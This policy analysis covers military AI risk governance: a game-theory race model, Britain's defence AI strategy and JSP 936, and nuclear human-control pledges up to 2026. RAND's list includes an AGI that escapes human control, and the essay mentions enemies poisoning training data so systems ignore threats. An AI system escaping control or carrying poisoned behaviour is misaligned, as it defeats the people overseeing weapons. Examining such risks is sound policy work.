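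Some of their proposals nevertheless depended on cooperation from those rivals. They wanted the United States to discuss AI and crisis stability in its existing strategic talks with Russia and to open similar talks with China. They asked for research into how to verify future arms control agreements on AI weapons and how to prevent the weapons from spreading. They also wanted Russia and China to commit to human control of nuclear launches.

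The commissioners also wanted the American armed forces to move quickly and be ready for AI by 2025. Speed is compatible with these proposals if it applies to testing as well as fielding, but it is harder to reconcile with them if a rival sees the American build-up and concludes that it has no time for talks. The commissioners' confidence in American testing also addresses only part of their warning, which covered interactions between weapons as well as failures.

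### The case for speed

A country that can no longer defend itself may lose everything else it values, including any influence over how safely others use AI. Weakness could also make war more likely, since a rival that expects an easy victory has less reason to hold back. If that war involved nuclear powers, the harm could easily exceed that of most accidents with a single weapon. On this view, falling behind could itself lead to catastrophe, and a ministry that counts only its own accidents overlooks much of the danger.

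Supporters of speed can add that a country that slows down alone doesn't remove unsafe systems from the world and may just give the lead to a government that tests less. A country two years ahead can spend a year on tests and still be ahead, a margin that a country already behind doesn't have. Leading countries may also have more influence over how others behave. The US Department of Defense planned to share its safety procedures with other nations to encourage responsible use, but this works only if those nations have some reason to adopt them.

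AI could also prevent some disasters. The department expected it to give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield and reduce civilian casualties. A system that identified aircraft more accurately might have saved the Tornado's crew. Delay therefore risks accidents too, because soldiers have to keep using older equipment that has its own faults.

This is a good argument for keeping a lead and for adopting AI that makes existing forces safer. It is a weaker argument for haste, because a lead allows more testing only if the government spends the extra time on it, and none of these texts commits a government to doing so. A government that believes it can never make up lost ground will find it very hard to pause for a year.

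### An invented race

A small example shows how much the argument depends on its assumptions. Suppose two states can each either test a new system thoroughly or rush it into service. A state that rushes while the other tests gains a lead worth 10, and the other loses 10. Each rushed system also has a 5% chance of causing an accident, perhaps a war, in which both states lose 100. One rushed system therefore lowers each state's average result by 5. Two lower it by about 10, because the chance of at least one accident is 9.75%. The table gives the average result for the first state.

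| First state's choice | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | −15 |
| Rush | 5 | about −10 |

Each state does better by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and end up with −10, although they could have had 0 if both had tested. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of speed are right that testing alone is the worst outcome for the state that does it, but their critics are also right that the race leaves everyone worse off.

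The example assumes that neither state can trust the other to test. In these years, governments gave each other reasons for suspicion. The State Council pointed to the developed countries, the Pentagon to China and Russia, and Stoltenberg to authoritarian regimes. Mishra and colleagues begin their report with declarations by Vladimir Putin, Xi Jinping and Donald Trump about leading or mastering AI, and any of the three could cite the other two as proof that he had to hurry. If the two states in the example could check each other's testing and punish cheating, they could both get 0. The commission's request for research on verification is therefore more important than its modest place in the debate suggests.

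The value of the lead matters just as much. If it falls from 10 to 3, testing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, because the risk of an accident outweighs the gain from being first. A lead is worth little if others soon catch up, as Danzig expected them to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, from 1945 to 1949, and could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Supporters of speed can reply that AI may be different if, for example, it let the leader disable an enemy's means of retaliation in one strike. The lead might then be worth far more than 10. The Chinese plan and the American summary both assume that being first matters a great deal, but neither offers evidence that AI would give the leader such an advantage.

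Adopting a system early helps less if the system is unreliable. If a rushed weapon works properly only half the time, the lead it gives might be worth 5, which is roughly cancelled by the expected harm from accidents. A rival with a large fleet of unreliable weapons may therefore be less far ahead than it looks. A ministry can also adopt different systems at different speeds. Of the four kinds of use that the US Department of Defense gave as examples in 2018, three concerned safer equipment, maintenance and supply, and office work. A ministry could adopt these quickly and take longer over weapons and over software that advises commanders in a crisis.

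The size of the accident can also reverse the result. With the lead back at 10 and the chance of an accident at 5%, testing is better whatever the rival does if an accident would cause a loss of more than about 210. If the loss would be 10,000, neither state should want to rush. But this is true only if both accept the 5%. Suppose one government thinks a rushed system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing that accident, and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 100. The first expects a loss of 5 from accidents and a lead worth 10, so it rushes. The second tests its own system and falls behind, yet by its own estimate it still faces an expected loss of 100 from its rival's system.

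## Britain's strategy names existential risk, 2022 onward

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published on 15 June 2022, commits the ministry to "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise" from AI. An American commission had given a similar warning, about unintended escalation, in 2021, but it could only advise. The British strategy is also a plan to adopt AI quickly. Since 2022 the ministry has published detailed rules for managing the risks of individual AI projects, but much less about how it would recognise an extreme risk.

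### The dangers in the strategy

The commitment appears in the executive summary and again in section 5.3, on future security policy, where the ministry adds that its risk management must acknowledge the uncertainty and be "suitably adapted" to it. The ministry gives no probabilities and doesn't list the risks it considers existential.

The strategy describes several dangers that could qualify as existential risks. AI might help someone develop new weapons of mass destruction. Automated disinformation could, in extreme circumstances, "overwhelm and paralyse critical national decision-making". AI in strategic systems might speed up escalation, although the Ministry of Defence thinks it could also help leaders model a crisis and avoid miscalculating. The ministry promises to keep nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of how those systems use AI.

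Section 5.2.3 explains how an accident could grow into a conflict. The ministry expects AI-enabled forces to become more common. They will operate faster, may be hard to tell from ordinary forces and may behave unexpectedly. Such behaviour might be deliberate or result from an unforeseen interaction between systems or enemy tampering. A captain who sees a foreign drone turn towards his ship would have little time to work out which. The ministry adds that some systems will "simply malfunction", especially if safety standards slip in "the rush to field new battlefield capability". With fewer people in control, the result could be "spirals of violence and escalation".

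The British strategy goes well beyond Directive 3000.09, which never mentions escalation, and beyond NATO's 2021 summary, which blames adversaries for most of the danger. The British ministry says that adversaries' appetite for risk will probably lead them to use AI unsafely, but it also accepts that accidents and interactions can cause a crisis that nobody wanted.

### Pace, scale and ownership

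One of the strategy's four objectives is to "adopt and exploit AI at pace and scale". The ministry warns that Britain must excel at using AI or "increasingly fall behind our allies and competitors". It rules out a "race to the bottom" in which states pursue military capability without safeguards. Yet it says its immediate challenge is to keep ethical issues, and related policies and processes, from impeding responsible development.

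A ministry can reconcile speed with caution by moving faster on some systems than on others. The strategy separates "AI Now", mature techniques that the ministry wants to roll out systematically, from "AI Next", cutting-edge research. This distinction depends on how mature a technique is, not on how much harm a failure could do. Software that recognises objects in photographs may be mature enough to count as "AI Now", but a mistake matters far more when the software is used to choose targets than to sort spare parts.

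The ministry also states that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Its head office sets policy, and each command or agency pursues the kinds of AI it needs. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team, and the Defence AI Centre, a technical body, keep the work coherent. This arrangement is reasonable for a technology used in both payroll software and missiles, but it is less suited to the dangers in section 5.2.3, many of which arise from interactions between systems. The navy and the air force could each manage their own systems well without anyone examining how both sets of systems would interact with a rival's in a crisis.

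The table compares the actions that address extreme risks with those that put the strategy into effect.

| Action | Named owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wargames, red-teaming (in which staff play the adversary) and scenario studies | None, though defence staff are to support two central government bodies | None |
| Codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures | None | None |
| Talks with potential adversaries | None | None |
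| Study of AI's effects on cyber, space and nuclear risks | None | None |
| Formal replies to the strategy | Every command and agency | Six months |
| Review of progress | Defence Technology and Innovation Board | Every year |
| Refresh of the strategy | Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, overseen by the board | After two years |

The first four actions also lack a threshold, such as a wargame finding that would oblige the ministry to delay a weapon. The nuclear pledge is the clearest fixed limit in this part of the strategy. The ministry's four immediate priorities were better data, a working AI Centre, a responsible approach to AI, and technology plans. Britain could have set a date for drafting its own proposal for a code of conduct, though it cannot set one for Russia or China to accept a code.

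### Friendly critics and the panel they proposed

A week after the strategy appeared, Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues responded in *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two other research centres. They had commented on drafts of the strategy and were advising the ministry on how to reduce AI risks, so they were not hostile critics. They welcomed the reference to existential risk and especially the acknowledgement that AI could cause serious harm even when no adversary misused it.

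Their main concern was how the ministry would act on this. They found it unclear how officials would identify extreme risks, and pointed out that this may take different expertise from managing everyday ones. The ministry repeatedly promised to apply its existing safety regimes to AI, but they thought those regimes would often be insufficient to assure the behaviour and safety of modern AI. They wanted the ministry to reassess the regimes and explain how it would avoid putting AI into weapons or command systems too early.

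They argued that rapid deployment doesn't always benefit British defence and that some uses would require "strategic patience". They asked the ministry to set some red lines in advance, so that decisions about when AI was too risky would be consistent. They also recommended the "three lines" model from business, in which one group manages a risk, another oversees that work, and a third checks both independently.

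They proposed a panel of specialists in extreme risks and policy foresight to advise on such risks, and offered to support it. The offer gave them some interest in the outcome, but the proposal addressed a real gap because the strategy assigned the task to nobody.

The ministry had already set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in 2021. The panel, made up of experts from defence, universities, industry and civil society, helped write the five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the policy paper published alongside the strategy. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They require clear means of human control but, unlike the American and NATO principles, do not specifically mention switching a system off.

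The ethics panel's remit is broad enough to include catastrophic harm. The ministry describes the panel's work as advice on principles, draft policies and case studies. It had met ten times by October 2025. In its public accounts of outside advice from 2024 and 2025, the ministry describes only this panel and reports no separate one on extreme risks.

### The Lords ask for caution

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The ministry answered in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), which reprints the committee's recommendations.

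The Lords wanted Britain to define "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons, arguing that it could not make meaningful policy without definitions. The ministry refused because it expected campaigners to use any official definition as the basis for a treaty banning certain weapons. It did not want such a treaty while Russia was at war in Ukraine and other adversaries were unlikely to comply. It also objected that a definition based on what a system could do might include weapons whose operators had disabled their autonomous functions. These are arguments against a ban more than against definitions. Without agreed terms, Parliament will find it harder to check whether the riskiest weapons receive the most scrutiny.

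The Lords recommended that the government not use AI-enabled autonomous weapons in ways that could unintentionally increase the risk of escalation. Taken literally, that would be very restrictive, because almost any new weapon might increase that risk in some crisis. The ministry neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, but listed work in progress, including research and expert consultations on "inadvertent military escalation at times of tension". It gave no date for finishing the work and did not say what result would change its plans. It responded to the Lords' call for a ban on AI in nuclear command and control by repeating its pledge of human political control.

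The government had also told the Lords that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the Lords said they had "not found this yet to be the case". This criticism had more effect, and the UK Ministry of Defence admitted that it had more to do and promised to publish the ethics panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference.

It was less willing to concede that its safety regimes were inadequate. It called them "robust and effective" and said it was assessing how they might need to evolve.

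### Four weeks on deep uncertainty

In March 2024 the ministry and the Foreign Office commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to study how military AI could affect strategy. The resulting report, *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), explains that most earlier work had dealt with the battlefield or with civilian AI. The researchers had four weeks, in which they reviewed around 200 publications from an initial list of about 1,500, interviewed 54 officials and outside experts for up to an hour each, and drew on seven workshops and webinars.

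The interviewees included people from the ministry, GCHQ, Google DeepMind, the arms maker BAE Systems and the software company Palantir, as well as researchers on existential risk and nuclear weapons. This is a good range for such a short study, although several of the companies sell or hope to sell AI to armed forces. The interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how likely those risks are.

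Black and colleagues describe deep uncertainty about AI's effects as one of their most important findings. They consider expected loss useful when planners are confident about both the probability and the impact of an event. For military AI, they think it more promising to start with plans that minimise regret across the widest possible range of plausible futures. Planners could move to detailed risk models as they learn more about what AI can do and how armed forces use it.

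The study did not carry out such an analysis, because its authors lacked the time and data. Instead they chose ten priority issues from the interviews and literature:

- economic disruption and economic warfare;
- manipulation of information, for example with deepfakes;
- changes in the productivity, size and lethality of armed forces;
- erosion of the rules-based international order;
- repression by governments that use AI, and the export of their methods;
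- stronger non-state groups, which might build biological weapons;
- changes in the balance between attack and defence;
- escalation;
- effects on nuclear weapons;
- artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, which might not share human goals.

They rated each issue by the kind of harm it could do. "Significant" meant a disadvantage in hostile activity short of war, "severe" a disadvantage in a conventional war, and "catastrophic" a potential "for catastrophe or existential threat". The four concerns they considered most pressing were manipulated information, stronger non-state groups, AGI, and the linked effects of AI on attack, escalation and nuclear deterrence.

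Black and colleagues deliberately gave no likelihoods, which was honest but limits how a minister can use the list. Deepfakes that confuse a government in a crisis and an AGI that escapes human control are both among the most pressing concerns, and the ratings don't show which should get additional funding. The researchers called their assessment tentative and said the government urgently needed to conduct a proper one and keep it up to date. They also suggested giving AI risks more attention in national risk registers and defence planning.

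Black and colleagues also looked to earlier agreements for lessons, and described the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union as a successful model. It set rules for ships that met at sea and ways to report and calm any incident. The agreement resembles the codes of conduct in Britain's 2022 strategy, but applying such rules to AI is harder because outsiders struggle to tell how autonomous a weapon is, whereas a captain can see a ship come too close. The researchers recommended confidence-building measures with allies such as the United States and competitors such as China. They also wanted Britain to speed up its own adoption of AI and slow its adversaries', which could make China less willing to talk.

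### Joint Service Publication 936

In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. Staff have to comply where the text says "must". The directive turns the five principles of *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* into procedures. It applies to far more than weapons, including software that recommends courses of action to a headquarters, which America's Directive 3000.09 barely covers. It warns that plausible but wrong output from generative AI may lead people into poor decisions, and recommends that staff identify other sources for any advice a system gives.

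Each use of AI receives a risk rating, from minor to critical, based on the likelihood and impact of harm. The service or agency concerned can approve projects rated minor or moderate. Projects rated major require ministry-level oversight, for example by the ministry's investment committee. Critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers.

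The directive therefore makes the second permanent secretary responsible for high risks, a responsibility the 2022 strategy had not assigned. Under that strategy, the second permanent secretary also helped to drive the adoption of AI across defence. The same official chairs the ethics panel and receives the annual assurance statements. Whittlestone and colleagues had recommended an independent third line of checks to avoid relying too heavily on the people responsible for delivery.

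The rating system also depends on estimates of likelihood. Two months earlier, RAND Europe had advised that such methods work best when planners are confident in their figures. The UK Ministry of Defence sensibly tells whoever owns a risk to understand the uncertainty and explain it to everyone involved. It leaves risk management itself to an older manual, JSP 892. Whittlestone and colleagues had questioned this kind of arrangement, although JSP 936 adds ethical assessments and other checks specific to AI.

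The ministry's way of deciding who must approve a project can also understate the risk. Officials go by the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the safeguards are in place and "working as intended". Suppose, with invented figures, that a targeting program has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster without its safeguards and a 1 in 100,000 chance with them, which is its residual risk. If the safeguards fail 5% of the time, the true chance is 0.05 × 1/100 + 0.95 × 1/100,000, or about 1 in 2,000. That is some 50 times higher than the residual risk, so the project might go to too junior an approver. The directive does require staff to analyse how systems could fail, so a careful assessor might catch this.

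The directive could also miss shared flaws. When AI replaces people or older software, the directive in some cases lets a project aim for performance at least equivalent overall to what it replaces, and a fleet with a shared flaw could meet that standard on average. Another paragraph requires staff to consider "inter-system emergent effects and cascaded failures", which is closer to the danger described in section 5.2.3 of the strategy. That paragraph doesn't explain how a project team could test for interactions with a rival's secret systems.

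The nearest thing to a precautionary rule is a requirement to halt development or deployment safely if "catastrophic risks are present". Work may resume once staff can manage the risks sufficiently. The rule does not define what makes a risk catastrophic or how plausible it must be, so it could be read strictly enough to stop any weapon that might start a war, or loosely enough to leave the decision to whoever rated the project. The ministry's example, an operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds, would not cover a weapon that works as designed but alarms a nuclear rival.

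The ministry also decided against listing acceptable and unacceptable systems. It argues that compliance depends on how a system works, and that the ministry could make most ideas safe and responsible with the right design and human control. This allows for differences between systems such as a missile defence at sea and a drone over a city. It also means the red lines Whittlestone and colleagues requested are mostly missing.

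### Since the directive

The ministry's cover note to JSP 936 calls the policy in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to apply it were still in development. Teams that could not yet comply had to understand the risk and plan how they would comply. The framework for rating ethical risks was due in a second volume, though officials had circulated preliminary guidance. The *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes* (2024) record the point that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must allow for training and technical checks. At the same May 2024 meeting, the panel heard how the army and the agency that buys submarines were putting the policy into practice.

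By October 2025, 17 defence organisations, including the company that makes Britain's nuclear warheads, had each nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises these officers' first statements and calls the ministry's implementation "formative". It concludes that the ministry's level of governance matches its level of AI activity, but this rests on the organisations' self-reports. It also acknowledges that poor assurance could lead the ministry to use systems too late, or too soon, while they are unsafe. The report covers how well the ministry is organised, not the wider effects of AI. In June 2026, Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* was still examining the practical challenges of applying the directive.

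The Military Aviation Authority (2025) has taken up the strategy's point about uncertainty more directly, warning that AI in aircraft may create safety risks that are difficult to quantify. It told those responsible to include these risks, and the uncertainty in any figures, in the aircraft's safety case, the documented argument that it is safe to fly. The notice deals with air safety, so it would help to prevent a crash more than a war. But it shows that a ministry can ask for figures and also require its staff to state how uncertain those figures are.

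The government's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 put more weight on readiness for war. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the review treats innovation in AI and digital warfare as key to making the armed forces "stronger and safer", and commits Britain to world-leading innovation in autonomous systems. In response, the ministry stressed good governance and said its 2022 case for using AI had "only strengthened".

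The 2022 strategy was due for a refresh in June 2024. That February, the ministry told the Lords that it was "refreshing our AI policy" and would consider how to apply the Bletchley Declaration more explicitly. Twenty months later, in *Laying the Groundwork*, it traced its policy to the 2022 papers and JSP 936 and mentioned no new strategy. The commitment to consider existential risks therefore seems to have survived mainly because the ministry hasn't replaced the 2022 strategy.

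The wording has had less influence on the rules that followed. RAND Europe included "existential threat" in its top category of harm, but its study is not binding. JSP 936, which staff must follow, refers to "catastrophic risks" in its rule on halting projects and to "critical" risks in its approval system. The ministry must review JSP 936 at least every two years, so the first review is due by November 2026.

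## Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, 2021 to 2026

Britain has promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human control. Between 2021 and 2026, the United States, France and China made similar promises, the US Congress wrote one into law, and the UN General Assembly demanded human control from every nuclear-armed state. Governments have not made such specific commitments about any other extreme risk from military AI. But most of the work in nuclear command and control happens before anyone decides to launch, and several of these promises cover little of that work.

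### From sensor to launch

Automation has a long history in nuclear operations. From the late 1950s, an American computer network combined data from hundreds of radars to help defend North America against Soviet bombers, as McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues note in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), a study for the US State Department. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, uses "AI" here to mean systems trained on large datasets, rather than those that follow prewritten rules. Militaries could use such systems at any of six steps in nuclear operations.

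1. Sensing. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars track objects in flight. AI could pick out faint signals, but it might mistake a natural effect for a missile if its training data contained no examples of that effect. Every later step would then start from a false picture.
2. Warning. Software combines the sensors' reports and alerts officers if they look like an attack. If one model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single fault could make two separate sources seem to agree.
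3. Analysis. Officers work out what the other side is doing and why, and AI could search intelligence reports for them. If it mistakes an exercise for preparations for war, they will be readier to believe a false warning the next day.
4. Advice. Planning software sets out a leader's options and their likely results. A leader in a hurry may choose from the list without noticing what it omits, such as waiting for a second source.
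5. Authorisation. The leader gives an order and proves that it is genuine. An AI system with the power to authorise a strike would turn an error in any of the first four steps directly into an order.
6. Launch. Crews check the order and fire. Automation here would remove the last people who might question it, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight.

CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) identifies three factors that determine how dangerous a particular use of AI is: the role people play, whether AI favours attack or defence, and how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure, a part whose breakdown disables the whole. The shared model in the second step is one such part.

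RSIS adds that developers have little data for training or testing such systems, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in real operations. An enemy might also corrupt the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker outside Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what the warnings meant. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

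Petrov reported the alarm as false because he thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he knew the system was new, and the ground radars had not confirmed an attack. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the software had misidentified as rocket flames.

The error began at the sensing stage, and the warning stage did not catch it. Petrov caught it at the analysis stage because he expected a real attack to involve more missiles, and the software had no rule about the likely size of an attack. Programmers could have added one, but they would have had to foresee the need for it, and they had not foreseen that clouds could cause a false alarm.

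It is probably an overstatement to say, as people sometimes do, that Petrov saved the world, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too. His case shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but not how often people do. In 2003, by contrast, a Patriot crew believed a false warning on their screen and shot down a British Tornado.

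### What the governments promised

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked the United States to affirm publicly that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" and to seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commission described human control as existing American policy, so it wasn't asking the armed forces to give anything up.

In June 2022, Britain pledged to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons. The word "political" suggests that neither a machine nor a military officer may take control.

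The United States, Britain and France went into more detail that summer, in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the warning and advice that come before a launch. The American Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used nearly the same words about the president's decisions. In February 2023 the United States put a similar clause into a declaration on military AI that it hoped other countries would endorse, but had removed the clause by November.

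In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, said the United States would welcome the same commitment from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. China partly made that commitment on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was the first such understanding between the two countries, but it covered only the decision itself, so a government could automate every step before that and still keep its word.

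### Rules inside the United States

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for the use of AI in national security. Among other prohibitions, it barred government agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. This was an instruction to American officials, unlike the 2022 pledge, which was a promise to other governments.

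The framework's standing in late 2026 is uncertain. It accompanied a presidential memorandum that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies made under it. The revocation did not in itself cancel the framework, but a president can withdraw or replace it without asking Congress.

The defence act that Congress passed in December 2024 set a more durable policy, which stands until Congress changes it. Under this policy, the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". But the wording is weak, with "should" rather than "must", and there is no penalty. The human action it protects comes after the president has decided, so it would do little if a president relied on faulty automated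 advice.

A 2023 bill from Senator Edward Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and others would have gone further, barring federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress.

In October 2025 the Trump administration joined Britain and France in repeating the 2022 pledge at the United Nations, including the word "informing". As of late 2026, the United States has a statutory policy that covers the execution of a nuclear decision and a broader political pledge that nobody can enforce. The framework would join the two if it still applies.

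### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mexico led the effort, and the UN names Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors. None of the six countries has nuclear weapons.

In the non-binding General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), UN member states warned that malfunctions, intrusions and people's bias towards trusting machines could lead to "accidental, unintended or unauthorized use" of nuclear weapons, but gave no probability. They demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems. They also urged nuclear powers to publish doctrines on how they would keep that control, and to share information with other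 states voluntarily, as far as national security allowed.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Argentina and Burundi had also voted against it in committee, where the vote was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

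Three of these governments therefore voted against a resolution asking for much of what they had already promised. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), delivered for all three, criticizes the resolution for not sufficiently reflecting the potential benefits of AI, and then repeats their pledge. RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers also wanted to avoid creating expectations about their conduct, even non-binding ones. This is plausible because the resolution, unlike the 2022 pledge, asks for published doctrines and details of how they work.

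According to RSIS, Russia called the discussion premature because the nuclear powers had not yet held it among themselves. Russia was not a party to any of the pledges above, so its case would be stronger if it had offered a pledge when the United States asked. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the Western powers. Pakistan thought the resolution overlooked risks outside command systems, as well as differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose.

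The United Nations reported that the Assembly also adopted a broader resolution on military AI, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia also voted against it. Britain, France and China neither opposed it nor abstained, so their reservations seem to have been about the nuclear text. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that American diplomats now saw a risk of "centralized control over a critical technology".

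The table compares the main texts.

| Date | Source | What people must control | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Britain | Its nuclear weapons | None |
| July 2022, repeated 2025 | United States, Britain, France | Actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | None |
| October 2024 | White House framework | The same, for the president's decisions | Binds agencies if still in force |
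| November 2024 | United States and China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | None |
| December 2024 | US Congress | The execution of the president's decision | Statutory policy, no penalty |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Whole command, control and communications systems | None |

The Assembly put the subject on its agenda again for 2026. The wider diplomacy has gone badly. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) noted that the NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus. Mexico has continued its efforts, and in November 2026 its foreign minister, Roberto Velasco, described an initiative to keep AI from ever deciding whether to use any weapon of mass destruction, according to La Razón's *México busca impedir que IA decida uso de armas de destrucción masiva* (2026).

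### Why this risk became a rule

One explanation is that everyone agrees nuclear war would be terrible, the forbidden act is easy to describe, and armed forces lose little by giving it up. Other extreme risks lack at least one of these features. A clash between drones could also lead to nuclear war, but nobody has found a short way to describe which drones would cause one.

States agree only partly about the harm nuclear weapons would do. In January 2022 five nuclear powers, including Russia and China, affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. But in their 2025 statement, Britain, France and the United States rejected the implication in several other resolutions that any use of nuclear weapons would devastate all of humanity. Agreement about harm also can't explain why the promises are much firmer about machines ordering a nuclear war than about false warnings starting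 one, since the war would kill as many people either way.

The clarity of the rules explains more. A rule is harder to write clearly when it covers steps further back from the launch. "A machine must not order a nuclear strike" needs little interpretation, but "actions critical to informing" a decision might or might not include the software that filters satellite images. The transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) shows that Switzerland voted for the UN resolution but complained that it did not address what human control means for nuclear weapons in particular.

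Restrictions also give up more military benefit as they extend from the launch decision to intelligence analysis. Few leaders want a computer to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but they all want faster and better intelligence. This difference matters under deep uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nuclear war would do 1,000,000 units of harm and that automating the launch decision would bring 1 unit of military benefit. A ban is then worthwhile if automation adds more than one in a million to the chance of war, and almost anyone would accept that it might. If automated analysis brings 1,000 units of benefit, the threshold rises to one in a thousand. Planners don't know whether automated analysis would add that much to the chance of war, and can't even be sure that it would raise the chance instead of lowering it.

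A law North Korea adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. The law does not specify whether people or machines would carry out the strike. But a government that fears losing its leaders in the first hour of a war has more to lose by waiting for a human decision, and North Korea has not promised to wait for one. This gives partial support to the argument that governments are less likely to promise human control when they have more to lose by keeping that promise.

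The Western powers called human control their "long-standing" policy, so another possible explanation is that the rule records what leaders already wanted for reasons of power, with little analysis of AI behind it. The rule would still be useful, because a written promise makes it harder for a later government to drift away from the practice. But it is a poor precedent for risks where a rule would require armed forces to change what they do.

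### What the promises leave open

Several of the texts leave governments free to automate warning and advice. Even the Western pledge requires only "human control and involvement" in critical actions. An officer who reads a machine's summary and passes it on could arguably meet that requirement. General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions. Under that policy, a president could choose freely but base the choice on an account of the situation that software had assembled almost entirely.

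People may also defer to an AI system, particularly if it has been right for years and they have only minutes to decide whether to overrule it. RSIS notes that a system's recommendations can appear more objective than a colleague's, especially under pressure. McDonnell and colleagues add that operators can lose skills they no longer practise, and that faster systems can leave less time to decide.

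Other governments also can't check whether a state keeps its promise. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether an officer or a program wrote the assessment its president reads. Inspectors would need access to some of the most secret networks in the world, and the state could change the software after they left. A state's own legislators and auditors have a better chance, because the government can give them security clearances. CNAS recommends that the United States include AI in its reviews of the nuclear arsenal and develop criteria for exactly how and when to keep people in the loop. Rivals could not verify that the United States followed such criteria, but they would have something more precise to discuss.

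### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

The strongest case against strict limits is that AI could prevent some of these disasters. A better program might have recognised that the 1983 alarm came from sunlight on clouds. McDonnell and colleagues list other possible benefits, such as safer weapons, forces that are harder to destroy in a first strike, and more time for leaders to decide. If software identifies a signal in seconds, a president has longer to think. Japan abstained on the UN resolution because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Switzerland wanted the text to explain more fully how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war.

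A warning system that raises fewer false alarms can still make the world less safe if officers trust it too much. Suppose a system raises a false alarm once every ten years and officers catch 99% of them. They would then miss one every 1,000 years on average. A new AI system raises a false alarm only once a century, but officers trust it more and catch just 80%. They would now miss one every 500 years on average, twice as often as before. They would have to catch at least 90% for the new system to be as safe as the old one.

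These figures are invented, and nobody could measure the real ones before deploying the system, because a false alarm that occurs once a century will rarely appear in a trial. A ministry could run the new software alongside the old for some years, without letting it alert anyone, and study every case where their results differed. That would reveal some faults, but not how officers would behave in a crisis.

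False alarms may be harder to recognize in a crisis than in peacetime. McDonnell and colleagues assume that the most likely path to nuclear use runs through a major conventional war. Petrov could dismiss a warning of five missiles because a surprise attack in peacetime would have involved hundreds. During a war between nuclear powers, an enemy might fire only five, so an officer would have much less reason to doubt the warning.

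### The case for automated retaliation

A few specialists want to automate the decision to launch. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in the online journal War on the Rocks that the United States needed a "dead hand", an AI-based system that would detect an attack and order a response the president had chosen in advance. They feared that stealthy and very fast missiles would leave a president too little time to respond, or kill the president first. They renewed the argument in 2024.

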